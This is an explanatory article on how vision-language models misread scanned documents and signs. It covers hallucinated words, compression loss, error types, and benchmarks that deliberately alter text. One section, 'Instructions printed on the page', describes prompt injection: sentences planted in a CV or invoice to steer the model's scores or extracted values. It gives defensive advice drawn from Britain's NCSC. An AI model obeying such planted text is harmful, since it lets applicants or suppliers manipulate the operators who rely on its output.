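In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, presented at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Shu, Lin and colleagues looked for the source of such errors inside the decoder. They studied scene text, which is text in photographs of things such as signs and packaging. When they changed "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa", models still answered with the original words. The researchers call these plausible but visually wrong answers semantic hallucinations.

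To measure the problem, the team built TextHalu-Bench, a set of 1,740 examples from public image collections. It focuses on isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings, which are hard to guess from context. In one task the model lists the words in the picture, and in the other it answers a multiple-choice question whose wrong options include lookalikes, such as a zero for a capital "O".

The score is F1, which falls when a model misses text or adds wrong text. People scored 96.8 out of 100, GPT-4o scored 45.3, and a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 48.3. Newer models have replaced these two, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. They also aren't hallucination rates, because the set includes partly hidden and low-contrast text that a model may fail to make out.

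A decoder passes its vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises the result of the one before. For each wrong token, the team calculated what every layer would have predicted if the output had come directly from that layer:

S = P(wrong token) / (P(wrong token) + P(right token))

A higher S means a stronger preference for the wrong token. Some intermediate layers were more likely than others to give the right token, even though the final answer was wrong. The team measured what share of each layer's attention within the image went to the region containing the text. Layers that paid less attention to the text tended to have a higher S, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.80 across two models and three datasets.

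Shu and colleagues conclude that semantic hallucination is closely tied to attention inside the language model drifting away from the text. The correlation is strong, but it doesn't prove that the drift causes the errors. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also found their arithmetic effect in the decoder's late layers, although their method couldn't detect the digit in earlier layers.

The remedy Shu and colleagues propose requires no retraining. Its first step, ZoomText, estimates where the text is from the model's own attention. It picks the 128 visual tokens that receive the most attention from the question, then discards those whose attention pattern hardly changes between the first and last layers. The second step, Grounded Layer Correction, finds the layer with the most attention on the remaining region and blends its vectors into those of the last layer:

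H(new) = 0.9 × H(last layer) + 0.1 × H(chosen layer)

On TextHalu-Bench, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 48.3 to 53.8 and Mini-Monkey's from 46.5 to 50.6. LLaVA-NeXT, which started out weaker at reading text, gained only 0.6 points. Completely replacing the last layer's vectors worked badly.

These gains support the team's explanation, but they close only a small part of the gap with human readers. The method also takes extra computing time and needs access to the model's internal vectors, which customers of a commercial service normally don't have.

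### Compressing a page into a few visual tokens

Errors can also start before the decoder. *Detached Skip-Links and R-Probe* (2026) gives the example of "appie" read as "apple". The encoder may have lost the detail that distinguishes an "i" from an "l", or the visual tokens may contain it in a form the decoder doesn't use well. The final text doesn't show which happened.

A system is more likely to lose detail when it compresses a page into very few tokens. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, tested how far a page could be compressed, since long documents take less computation to process with fewer tokens. Their encoder divides an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches. A network with 80 million parameters first compares patches within small windows. A compressor then reduces the 4,096 patch tokens to 256, and a network with 300 million parameters relates these to one another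 across the whole page. The decoder has 3 billion parameters but uses only about 570 million of them at a time.

Other settings use 64 to 400 tokens per page. For very large pages such as newspapers, the system can cut the image into tiles, using 100 tokens for each tile and 256 for an overview.

At the 256-token setting, each token represents a square of 64 by 64 pixels. If software shrinks an A4 scan made at 300 dots per inch to fit, each square covers about 220 by 220 pixels of the original. An invoice total on such a scan might be about 150 pixels wide and 35 high, so a single token may have to represent the whole amount and parts of the lines above and below.

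Wei and colleagues report about 97% precision when a page has fewer than ten text tokens for each visual token, and about 60% at twenty. These figures include any help from context. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from about 90% to 20% without that help. In the smudge example, compression would weaken the image odds and give the context more influence.

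Better visual tokens can reduce this dependence. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers trained MonkeyOCRv2's encoder to preserve enough detail to reconstruct the page's pixels as well as its text. Accuracy on scrambled text rose from 55.4% to 72.1%.

### General, specialised and two-stage systems

A general-purpose VLM such as GPT-6 learns from photographs, charts, conversations and documents. Developers train an OCR-specialised VLM mainly on page images paired with transcripts, and usually fix its output format. DeepSeek-OCR's training data was 70% OCR material, 20% general images and 10% plain text.

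Specialising a model for OCR doesn't seem to create a new way of reading. Huangfu and colleagues compared models before and after OCR training and found that 17 to 20 of the top 20 attention heads for each task stayed the same. Training mostly changed how much each head contributed. A specialised VLM is therefore still a language model copying from an image, and it can have a language prior. Lee and colleagues judge this prior to be generally weaker in specialised models than in general-purpose ones, though the two groups overlap.

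Two-stage systems first find the regions of a page, then have a VLM read them one at a time. *PaddleOCR-VL* (2025) uses a separate detector to locate text, tables and other elements and put them in order, then a VLM with 0.9 billion parameters to read each region. Its developers wanted to avoid the unstable layouts and hallucinations that they associate with reading a complex page in one pass. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) uses one model for both stages, finding the regions on a shrunken copy of the page and then transcribing the cropped pieces.

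Finding regions first gives each passage a known place on the page, although the region may be a whole paragraph or table. Each output is shorter, and a repetition loop is more likely to spoil one region than the whole page.

Cropping also removes some misleading context. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, rewriting fell from 30% to 6% when GPT-5.2 was given only the area around the word. But cropping too tightly removes useful context. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama had models read each handwritten symbol alone, accuracy on correct equations fell by at least 24 percentage points. As in a traditional pipeline, any region the detector misses is lost.

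## Kinds of error to look for in the output of a vision-language model

*When Low CER is Not Enough*, a July 2026 study by Marina Gardella, Camilo Mariño and colleagues, is a good starting point for cataloguing VLM errors because it measures error rates and also examines the text the models produced.

The documents come from the Berrutti Archive, a collection of more than three million microfilmed pages, mostly from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Most are typewritten reports by government agencies, and human rights investigators use them as evidence. The scans are pure black and white, so a reader can't use shades of grey to tell ink from dirt. Uruguay's national human rights institution authorised the release of 175 pages.

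Gardella and colleagues ran 17 systems on these pages: four traditional engines, ten VLMs specialised for OCR and three general-purpose VLMs. Because the archive is sensitive, they used only models that run on local machines, so the results don't cover GPT, Claude or Gemini.

Every model that accepts free-form instructions received the same prompt, which described the page as a typewritten document from the dictatorship. The model had to return plain text in reading order, preserve the spelling, dates and numbers, and write "ilegible" in brackets for unreadable passages. The prompt also included the lines "Do not correct or expand abbreviations. Do not invent missing text." Systems with a built-in OCR prompt used that prompt instead.

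The team calls an error a hallucination if the text is linguistically plausible but the image contradicts it or contains no direct visual evidence for it. Writing a suitable word that isn't on the page is therefore a hallucination, while reading "e" as "c" on a worn page is an ordinary recognition error. An operator can apply this definition by comparing the output with the page, without knowing how the model works. Some cases remain unclear, though. If 1,480 becomes 1,430, the operator can't tell from the output whether the model confused two similar digits or substituted a more likely number.

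### Why the mean and the median disagree

The ranking of the systems depends on the average used. The table shows the CER and WER for three of them. In reasoning mode, Qwen 3.6 generates intermediate steps before its answer. DocTR is a traditional engine that uses neural networks.

| System | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% | 15.12% |
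| docTR | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% | 31.43% |
| Tesseract | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% | 41.21% |

Qwen's median CER is less than a third of docTR's, but its mean CER is slightly higher. Qwen transcribed most pages almost perfectly but failed badly on a few, and those few raised its mean a lot while hardly affecting its median.

A small number of failed pages could explain Qwen's mean CER of 11.17% over 175 pages. If its CER was 2% on every ordinary page, about 16 pages that came back empty, each with a CER of 100%, would raise the mean to that level. So would three pages with repetition loops and a CER of about 600% each.

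The reversal doesn't appear in the WER, where Qwen is well ahead on both averages. DocTR's mistakes are small but widespread, and they affect a quarter of the words on its median page. The two systems therefore aren't equally useful, even though their mean CERs are similar. Someone using Qwen has to find a few ruined pages, while someone using docTR has to deal with small errors almost everywhere.

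### A working catalogue

The following table lists nine kinds of error, with invented examples from an invoice. The last column covers the reading step of a traditional pipeline, not any extraction software that comes after it.

| Error | Example | How it shows | Can a traditional engine make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | "Hause" becomes "House" | No sign; the text may look cleaner than the page | Yes, if it uses a dictionary |
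| Swapped name or date | 12 March becomes 12 May | No sign, unless another record disagrees | Sometimes, usually between similar-looking words |
| Invented addition | A fourth line item on an invoice with three | More entries than on the page | Stray characters often, whole entries rarely |
| Omitted passage | The last line item is missing | Short output; the items don't add up to the total | Yes, often |
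| Repetition loop | One line item appears 200 times | Very long output | No, if its design ties the text to positions in the image |
| Wrong script | A Greek name in Latin letters | Characters from an unexpected alphabet | Yes, if its character set includes both |
| Wrong field | The subtotal appears as the total | The value is on the page, but the sums disagree | No, but the extraction step after it can |
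| Page text followed as an instruction | A printed sentence tells the reader to leave out a charge | Perhaps no sign | No, but a language model later in the pipeline can |
| Completed illegible text | A torn "1,4?0.00" becomes "1,480.00" | No sign | Sometimes; garbled text or a gap is more usual |

### Corrected spelling and swapped names

On the Uruguayan pages, Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelled word "avejas" but not "permamentes" (for "permanentes"), despite a prompt to preserve the spelling. This inconsistency makes the corrections harder to notice, because a reader who sees one original misspelling in the transcript may assume that all of them have survived. DocTR didn't appear to correct spelling, though it misread some letters in the same examples.

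Training on old spelling doesn't always prevent these corrections. For *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to transcribe eighteenth-century English print, using about 195,000 images of single lines with the original spelling. The model still changed "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "imploy" to "employ". When TrOCR, a recogniser built only for OCR, made such changes, it mostly just split joined letters such as "æ".

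The Qwen model nevertheless had the lower CER, 0.60% against 1.05%. The evidence that it modernised more is fairly weak and comes largely from examples, because the two models normalised spelling at similar overall rates once Vesalainen and colleagues excluded the old long "s". Tests on deliberately altered text give better estimates of how often models rewrite.

Swapped names are more serious. In the Uruguayan documents, some models replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another. The replacement fitted the sentence, and in most cases the original was clearly legible. Gardella and colleagues think names and dates are especially vulnerable because the context does less to determine them. For example, the rest of a sentence may make it clear that a word is a country but not which country it is.

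A swap like this barely changes the error rate. A hypothetical misreading of "Uruguay" as "Paraguay" would add three character edits, or 0.15% of a 2,000-character page. Ordinary words can change too. Vesalainen's Qwen model turned "Groans of the Britains" into "Gentleman of the Britains", and "rigorously enforced" into "merely enforced".

Traditional engines also turn words into other real words, only less often. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five open VLMs with two traditional engines, Tesseract and Kraken, on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. They counted how many of the misread words were words that exist in the language:

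| Misreadings that are real words | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Five VLMs together | 27.2% | 44.5% |
| Tesseract | 21.2% | 34.3% |
| Kraken | 17.1% | 21.9% |

A spell-checker can't find any of these errors, whichever engine made them. To catch a swapped supplier name, software needs to check it against a source such as the company's supplier list, and even this fails if the wrong name is also on the list. The VLMs also varied. In Greek, LightOnOCR-1B had a share of 16.3%, lower than either traditional engine's.

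### Invented additions

Some VLMs added names to lists in the Uruguayan archive even though the print was clear. In an archive of state repression, this may be the most harmful kind of error listed here, because it puts a person into a record that never mentioned them. An added name raises the CER only in proportion to its length.

Models can also invent text when extracting fields. In *UNIKIE-BENCH*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 general-purpose models on receipts, invoices, forms and other documents. In one of their examples, a model returned an address that appeared nowhere on the page. They consider this a particular problem when the requested field is missing or incomplete. An operator can test for it by including documents that lack a field and checking whether the system leaves it empty.

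Traditional OCR engines also insert text. Extra words or fragments made up 16.5% of Tesseract's errors in the Greek test, compared with about 2% for four of the five VLMs. But many of Tesseract's additions are probably scraps of obvious noise, which are easier to spot than a realistic name or address invented by a VLM.

Training can help a model read poor images more accurately while inventing less text. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) trained small Qwen models on video frames of packaging and other household objects, filmed by someone walking backwards so that the text became smaller and blurrier. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model produced 1.83 extra words for every word in the correct text. Training reduced this to 0.80 and raised the share of words the model read correctly from 57% to 70%. The trained model still produced a lot of extra text, though the frames were much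 worse than most office scans.

### Missing passages and repetition loops

When transcribing the Uruguayan pages, VLMs sometimes left out the beginning, the end or a section in the middle. The transcript may show no gap, as when a traditional pipeline loses a line. In extracted data, an omission may leave an empty field that looks the same as one left blank on the document.

Traditional engines may omit even more. *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026) sorted errors on a collection of handwritten manuscripts by type:

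| Share of each system's errors | Omission | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 47.7% | not a main category |
| Qwen | 11.9% | 15.9% |
| Fanar-2 | 11.9% | 16.5% |

Substitutions and omissions made up 97.2% of Tesseract's errors. QARI-OCR, a VLM trained specifically for Arabic, had the highest share of hallucinations, at 62.4% of its errors. The study sorted errors using rough rules, and these shares don't show how many errors each system made per page. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a system that produces text for more of the page will omit less and have more chances to invent text.

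A repetition loop typically begins after the model has transcribed some of the text correctly, and the text after that point is usually lost. Karamolegkou and colleagues counted a loop whenever the same token appeared at least five times in a row. They found loops on 1.1% of the Greek pages that olmOCR 2 transcribed and in 0.1% to 1.5% of Arabic lines, depending on the VLM. Kraken and Tesseract produced none.

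Even a few loops can dominate an average. LightOnOCR-1B looped on 49 of 3,197 Arabic lines, with a mean character error rate (CER) of 6,894% on those lines. This raised its mean CER over all lines from 234% to 335%. In a test on blurred Hindi-script text, loops in 2% of samples gave DeepSeek-OCR a mean CER of 73.7%, despite a median of 1.5%.

Loops can also break the format of extracted data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that return fields in JSON, a text format for structured data. Even after training for the task, a very small VLM with 256 million parameters produced unusable JSON in 30.7% of cases because it kept extending a list until it reached the output limit. Software detects broken JSON immediately, but it is less likely to detect an error when a model repeats a line item twice and then carries on, because the result is a valid record that lists the same purchase three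 times.

### Wrong scripts and wrong fields

Lee and colleagues found outputs in the wrong writing system when they tested VLMs on Korean and Chinese documents. They flagged an output if less than 1% of it was in the expected script, although more than 10% of the correct text was. Including other complete failures, Gemma4-E2B failed on 29.6% of the Chinese documents and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 on 14.3% of the Korean ones. On English, almost every model failed on at most 4 of 2,000 documents, so testing only in English would have revealed little of the problem.

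Often only a few letters are in the wrong script. The five VLMs tested by Karamolegkou and colleagues put Latin letters into 0.1% to 2.7% of Arabic lines, while the two traditional engines never did. Traditional engines can also mix scripts, however. In Greek, words that mixed the Greek and Latin alphabets made up 1.1% of Tesseract's errors, a larger share than for four of the five VLMs. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) reports that 69 of the 197 errors made by the traditional engine EasyOCR involved Devanagari numerals, which it either misread or wrote as Latin digits.

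A related error is adding formatting code that isn't on the page, such as HTML tags or mathematical typesetting commands. LightOnOCR-1B did this on 6.7% of the Greek pages. Software can find both kinds of error by looking for unexpected characters, but some are much harder for people to see. For example, a Greek capital "A" and a Latin one look the same on screen but don't match in a search.

Putting the right text in the wrong field is mainly an extraction error. In one example from Ji and colleagues, a model gave the net total as the gross amount, and in another it took an address from a nearby line. Both values were on the page, so checking that a value appears there won't catch the error. When Ji and colleagues ran this check on a large set of documents, models that scored similarly on it still differed a lot in how many fields they got right.

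Dates cause a similar problem. *Beyond Accuracy* found that commercial models tended to return every string that looked like a date when the task required a particular one. In the worst case, a Claude model returned 686 wrong dates along with 304 right ones. An invoice may carry an issue date, a delivery date and a due date, so requesting only "the date" makes this error more likely.

Wrong-field errors may be a small part of the total on forms with a fixed layout. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examined 497 errors that GPT-5.4-mini made on scanned behavioural questionnaires:

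| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Poor scan | 119 | 23.9% |
| Model misread a mark | 97 | 19.5% |
| Overwritten or corrected mark | 41 | 8.2% |
| Unclear mark | 27 | 5.4% |
| Model read the wrong row | 23 | 4.6% |

These are the main causes relevant here, and the researchers assigned them by judgement. If a model reads the wrong row of a questionnaire, it records a valid score for the wrong question, and there is usually no total to check the score against.

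### Instructions printed on the page

A VLM receives the operator's prompt and the text on the page as parts of one input. If the page contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it instead of transcribing it. Planting such a sentence to manipulate the model is called prompt injection.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that prompts a language model to score a CV. An applicant could add a sentence to the CV asking for a high score. A supplier could likewise add a sentence to an invoice to influence the values the model returns.

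Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the agency believes prompt injection may never go away completely, since language models don't distinguish data from instructions. The agency therefore advises organisations to limit the possible damage. In document capture, that could mean preventing the model that reads invoices from approving payments or changing supplier details. A traditional OCR engine only copies an injected instruction as text, but the danger returns if a language model then extracts fields from that text.

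### Completing illegible text

One part of a Uruguayan page was too damaged to read. Most of the VLMs filled it with plausible words, even though the prompt included a marker for unreadable passages. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from the models' language priors rather than the image. The specialised model Surya often misread unclear Spanish words as English ones, probably because it has a stronger prior for English.

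Human transcribers also fill gaps, and a historian who knows the period may do it very well. But a careful transcriber marks each guess, for example by putting the restored letters in square brackets, so that later readers know which letters were on the page. A VLM normally writes its guesses and its readings in the same way. A good transcriber also knows when context can't help, as with a missing digit in an account number.

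*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes an attempt to train a model to mark its guesses. The researchers first built KIE-HVQA, a set of questions about damaged identity cards, invoices, prescriptions and similar documents, with 2,000 training examples and 400 test questions. Software located the characters of each answer and blurred or covered some of them. GPT-4o and a large Qwen model then looked at each damaged character separately and judged whether it was visible, and a person settled any disagreement.

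Each character has one of three labels. If it is clear, the model should copy it. If it is partly hidden but a person could still recognise it, the model should include it and tag it as partly hidden. If nobody could recognise it, the model should tag it as hidden and leave a space in the final answer.

In the example "Beautiful", the "e" is partly hidden and the "ti" is completely covered. The correct answer is "Beau", two spaces and "ful", with a tag on the "e". A model that writes "Beautiful" loses points even though the word is right. This scoring is strict for an English word but sensible for a dose or an identity number.

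Without special training, models tended to guess characters that were hidden or partly hidden. On a food label with a hidden digit, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the carbohydrate content as 54.1 g. After training, it replaced the 4 with a tag marking a hidden character. GPT-4o read a sodium value as 224 mg without indicating that the middle digit was partly hidden.

### How the training rewards an honest gap

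He and colleagues started with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and trained it in two stages. First, they fine-tuned it on worked examples that included a written assessment of which characters were visible. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to the same question and a program scores them. The score combines three similarities to the correct answer:

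reward = c₁ × unclear characters + c₂ × clear characters + c₃ × final answer

The weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. Each similarity is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of character edits needed to turn one string into the other and n is the length of the longer string. For the food label, the correct final answer is "5 .1g", with a space for the hidden digit. The guess "54.1g" differs in one of five characters, so its similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, compared with 1.0 for an answer that keeps the space.

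The training method, called group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model generates four answers, three of which guess the digit and one of which leaves a space. Counting only the final answer, the guesses each receive a reward of 0.8 and the answer with the space receives 1.0, giving a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of about 0.087. The answer with the space therefore has an advantage of about 1.7, and each guess has an advantage of about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. An ordinary transcription test encourages guessing, because a guess sometimes scores a point and a space never does.

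The model's average score on KIE-HVQA was 52.2 out of 100 after the first stage of training and 58.1 after the second. GPT-4o scored 30.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0. On unclear characters alone, the trained model scored 61.3 and GPT-4o 36.1. When He and colleagues based the reward only on clear characters, the model scored 44.2 on unclear ones. The training did little harm to ordinary OCR. On three sets of such tasks, the model stayed within two points of the version they started with.

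He and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the lead over GPT-4o as an improvement of about 28 percentage points in "hallucination-free accuracy". The scores are averages of string similarity, not the share of hidden characters that a model invented. GPT-4o scored only 22.8 on clear characters, which it can normally read well, so much of its low score may come from an unfamiliar answer format that the trained model had practised. The preprint also lists identical scores for the smallest and largest Qwen models, which looks like a copying error. The experiment does show that a small model can learn to leave gaps, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

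Newer models are better at recognising when they can't read something, at least in simple cases. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, on images of random five-character codes. The models had to give the code, state whether it was readable and rate their confidence. When the text was less than half the size a model could usually read, the model never got the code right, but no model claimed to have read it more than 14% of the time.

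Vohra and Xu's results on photographs were less reassuring. They looked at multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly from enlarged sections of a photograph but not from the whole image, probably because the necessary detail was too small. The models could also choose an option saying that the image lacked enough detail. Given the whole image, the two Gemini models gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 43% and 48% of these cases, compared with 5% and 9% for the two Claude models.

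The researchers think the format explains much of the difference for Gemini. A model can guess from the plausible answers in a multiple-choice question, but a random code gives it no basis for a guess. An invoice with a faded total is probably more like the photographs, because a model can guess the total from the line items.

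## Tests in which the text on the page has been deliberately altered

An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish reading from guessing. If a model correctly outputs "problem", it may have read all seven letters, or it may have read three and guessed the rest. Researchers can tell these apart by printing an improbable spelling, such as "prbolem", in clear type and treating it as the correct answer. A model that changes it to "problem" is then marked wrong. The same page with normal spelling serves as a control.

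Every character in these tests is legible, so guessing is never justified. In the test on damaged identity cards by He and colleagues, by contrast, some characters were hidden, and the right response was to leave a gap.

### FaithC4: scrambled, lookalike and random words

Lee and colleagues, who work at Amazon, published a test set called FaithC4 in July 2026. They took passages from a large collection of web text, changed about 5% of the characters, and rendered each passage as a single page in small serif type. The set has 1,455 documents: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. There are three kinds of alteration:

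| Alteration | What changes | "standard" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | The order of the inner letters | sdanartd |
| Lookalike | Letters give way to similar-looking ones | stsndord |
| Random | Every letter gives way to a random one | xkpmewqi |

An English page has about 600 words, and the team altered 4% to 8% of them. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so on Chinese pages the team altered groups of four characters and left out the scrambled version.

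The team tested eight general-purpose VLMs, five specialised ones and two traditional engines. The prompt for the general-purpose models asked for all the text in the image and did not mention errors. Each system's score covers only the pages for which it produced usable output in every version, so repetition loops and refusals don't affect the results. The table gives the English word error rate (WER) on normal pages and the rise, in percentage points, on altered ones:

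| System | Normal pages | Scrambled | Lookalike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR (traditional) | 0.55% | +0.12 | +0.45 | +0.11 |
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.31% | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.34% | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro (specialised) | 0.16% | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B (specialised) | 0.14% | +1.40 | +1.10 | +0.21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.40% | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 |
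| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.30% | +3.31 | +3.04 | +1.33 |
| olmOCR-2-7B (specialised) | 0.25% | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1.38% | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 |

On altered pages, error rates rose by at most 0.72 points for the two traditional engines and by up to 6.90 points for the VLMs. Accuracy on normal pages did not predict these increases. olmOCR was slightly more accurate than Tesseract on normal pages, but on scrambled pages its word error rate was about 3.7%, compared with 0.5% for Tesseract.

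Lee and colleagues conclude that traditional engines are the most faithful, followed by specialised VLMs and then general-purpose VLMs, and that this order holds in all three languages. Their figures show exceptions. Even in English, Gemini-3-Flash did as well as the traditional engines, and olmOCR did worse than most of the general-purpose models. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B made slightly fewer errors on altered pages than on normal ones, while Tesseract made slightly more. In Korean, Tesseract's WER rose by only 3.59 points on random words but was already 40% on normal pages, so an engine that is little affected by odd spelling can still be inaccurate.

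The paper's "rewritten" rates appear to be shares of the models' errors, although the paper describes them as shares of the altered words. The table behind them sorts only errors, with no category for words the model copied correctly, and each row adds up to 100%. For olmOCR on scrambled words, the "rewritten" rate is 58.63%, but the model got only 4.81% of those words wrong, so it restored the original spelling in about 0.0481 × 0.5863, or 2.8%, of them. The same calculation gives 4.8% for InternVL3.5-4B, 1.2% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini-3-Flash, Tesseract and docTR restored none.

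### Errors in the words nobody changed

Most of the extra errors were in unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on normal pages. On pages with scrambled words, it got 2.93% of the unaltered words wrong, an error rate 7.3 times as high. For an average English page, that is about 16 errors among 555 unaltered words, compared with about two among the 44 scrambled ones. olmOCR's error rate on unaltered words rose about ninefold. Tesseract's rose only from 0.40% to 0.57%, and Gemini-3-Flash's from 0.35% to 0.41%.

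Lee and colleagues think that these errors and the rewriting have a common cause, because the models that rewrote more also tended to make more errors elsewhere. That is plausible, since one strange word could disturb the words that follow. However, the error rate also counts missing words. If a model skipped a line, it would miss both ordinary and scrambled words, which might explain why the two error rates were so close. The published figures don't separate skipped words from wrong ones.

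In either case, a reviewer who checks only the odd-looking strings on a page would miss most of the damage.

### A look inside one model

To find where rewriting starts, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word in yellow on the normal and altered versions of each English page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B what the word was. They then compared the vectors inside the model just before it began its answer for each version, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

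In the early layers, the vectors for the normal and altered pages were almost identical, with a similarity above 0.999. They began to separate around the middle of the network. By the last layer, the average similarity was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for lookalikes and 0.32 for random words. The model restored the original spelling of 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of the lookalikes, but none of the random words, where there was no real word to recover.

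Of the 20 scrambled words that the model restored, 19 were in the quarter of the sample whose final vectors had changed least. Lee and colleagues conclude that rewriting happens when the altered word's representation stays close to the original's. The association is very strong, but it may not be causal, because the model chooses its first output token from the last layer. If it is about to write "problem" for both the original and the scrambled word, the two vectors will be similar there.

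In one early layer and one late layer, the model gave a scrambled word about twice as much attention as the same word spelled normally, so it didn't simply overlook the altered words.

The model wrongly restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, but none of the 138 words with eight or more. In pictures of signs and packaging, however, Cheng and colleagues found that models rewrote long words more often. The difference may come from how the words were altered. Scrambling all the inner letters of a long word makes it hard to recognise, whereas one extra letter, as in "dolphiin", hardly disguises it.

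The percentages from this experiment don't carry over to normal transcription. Qwen3-VL-4B copied only 69% of the scrambled words exactly when asked for a single highlighted word, but it got about 96% of them right when transcribing whole pages. It also sometimes gave another word from the page, such as "keto" for "health" on a page listing diet audiobooks. Lee and colleagues attribute these answers to the disruption caused by the alteration. But the model also gave unrelated words for 2.8% of the normal versions, compared with about 4% of the altered ones, so in many cases it had probably failed to find the highlighted word.

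### Asking the model not to correct

An obvious remedy is to forbid corrections in the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested this on two small models, using a prompt that warned that the page might contain typos or random characters and told the model to transcribe everything exactly as it appears. The figures for the standard prompt come from a separate run and differ from those in the table above.

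| Model and prompt | WER, normal pages | Scrambled | Lookalike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, standard | 0.29% | +2.04 | +2.05 | +1.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no correction | 0.66% | +1.07 | +1.33 | +1.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, standard | 0.25% | +1.48 | +1.63 | +0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no correction | 0.34% | +1.04 | +1.10 | +0.50 |

The instruction removed roughly 30% to 50% of the extra errors. It also seemed to make the models less accurate on normal pages, though this effect is uncertain. When the team repeated the test with the models' reasoning mode on, Qwen3-VL generated no reasoning, yet its word error rate on normal pages returned to 0.29%.

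In studies of handwritten mathematics, telling VLMs not to correct errors helped but wasn't enough to rule out corrections. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama told ten VLMs to copy each equation exactly, even if it was wrong. All ten made fewer corrections, but six still made them at least twice as often as would be expected from their ordinary misreadings. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini silently corrected a student's quiz answer, 3 + 2 = 6, in one of three runs. Telling the model not to correct errors stopped this in repeated runs of that example, but the researchers warn that such corrections can't be entirely eliminated.

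Adding the instruction is cheap and worth trying, provided that the operator also checks accuracy on normal pages. It doesn't guarantee a faithful copy.

### Product codes on real documents

FaithC4's pages are artificial, so Lee and colleagues added a test on 150 real PDF documents about product compliance. The task was to find every ASIN, Amazon's ten-character product code (e.g. B0CNSR37BD). These codes are close to random strings to a language model.

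In the direct arrangement, a VLM extracted the codes from the page images. In the pipeline, an OCR system transcribed the pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then extracted the codes from the text. The two were compared on F1, a score that both missed and wrong codes reduce.

| Arrangement | System that reads the page | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | MinerU2.5-Pro | 99.1% |
| Pipeline | LightOnOCR-2-1B | 98.4% |
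| Pipeline | docTR | 96.1% |
| Direct | Qwen3.5-4B | 93.8% |
| Pipeline | olmOCR-2-7B | 93.5% |
| Pipeline | DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 91.9% |
| Pipeline | Tesseract | 86.4% |
| Direct | Gemma4-E2B | 77.6% |
| Pipeline | PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 74.5% |
| Direct | Gemma4-E4B | 68.6% |
| Direct | InternVL3.5-4B | 47.5% |
| Direct | Qwen3-VL-4B | 35.3% |

The median was 93.5% for the pipelines and 68.6% for the direct VLMs. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to separating reading from understanding. But every pipeline also used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to pick out the codes, while each direct VLM was a small model that had to both read the pages and find the codes. Nobody gave the images directly to Claude, so the test can't show how much of the gap comes from separating the two steps.

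The two best pipelines used specialised VLMs to read the page, and both beat the traditional OCR tools docTR and Tesseract.

Errors on FaithC4's random words partly predicted errors on real codes. Across the 12 systems, those whose WER rose more on random words tended to have a lower F1 on the codes (rank correlation −0.76). Qwen3-VL-4B was an exception, with a middling result on random words but the worst F1.

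### Whole pages of random strings

FaithC4 leaves most of each page intact, so a model still has plenty of normal context. In January 2026, Liang and colleagues removed that context. They tested DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses each page into a small number of visual tokens, at 64, 100 and 256 tokens.

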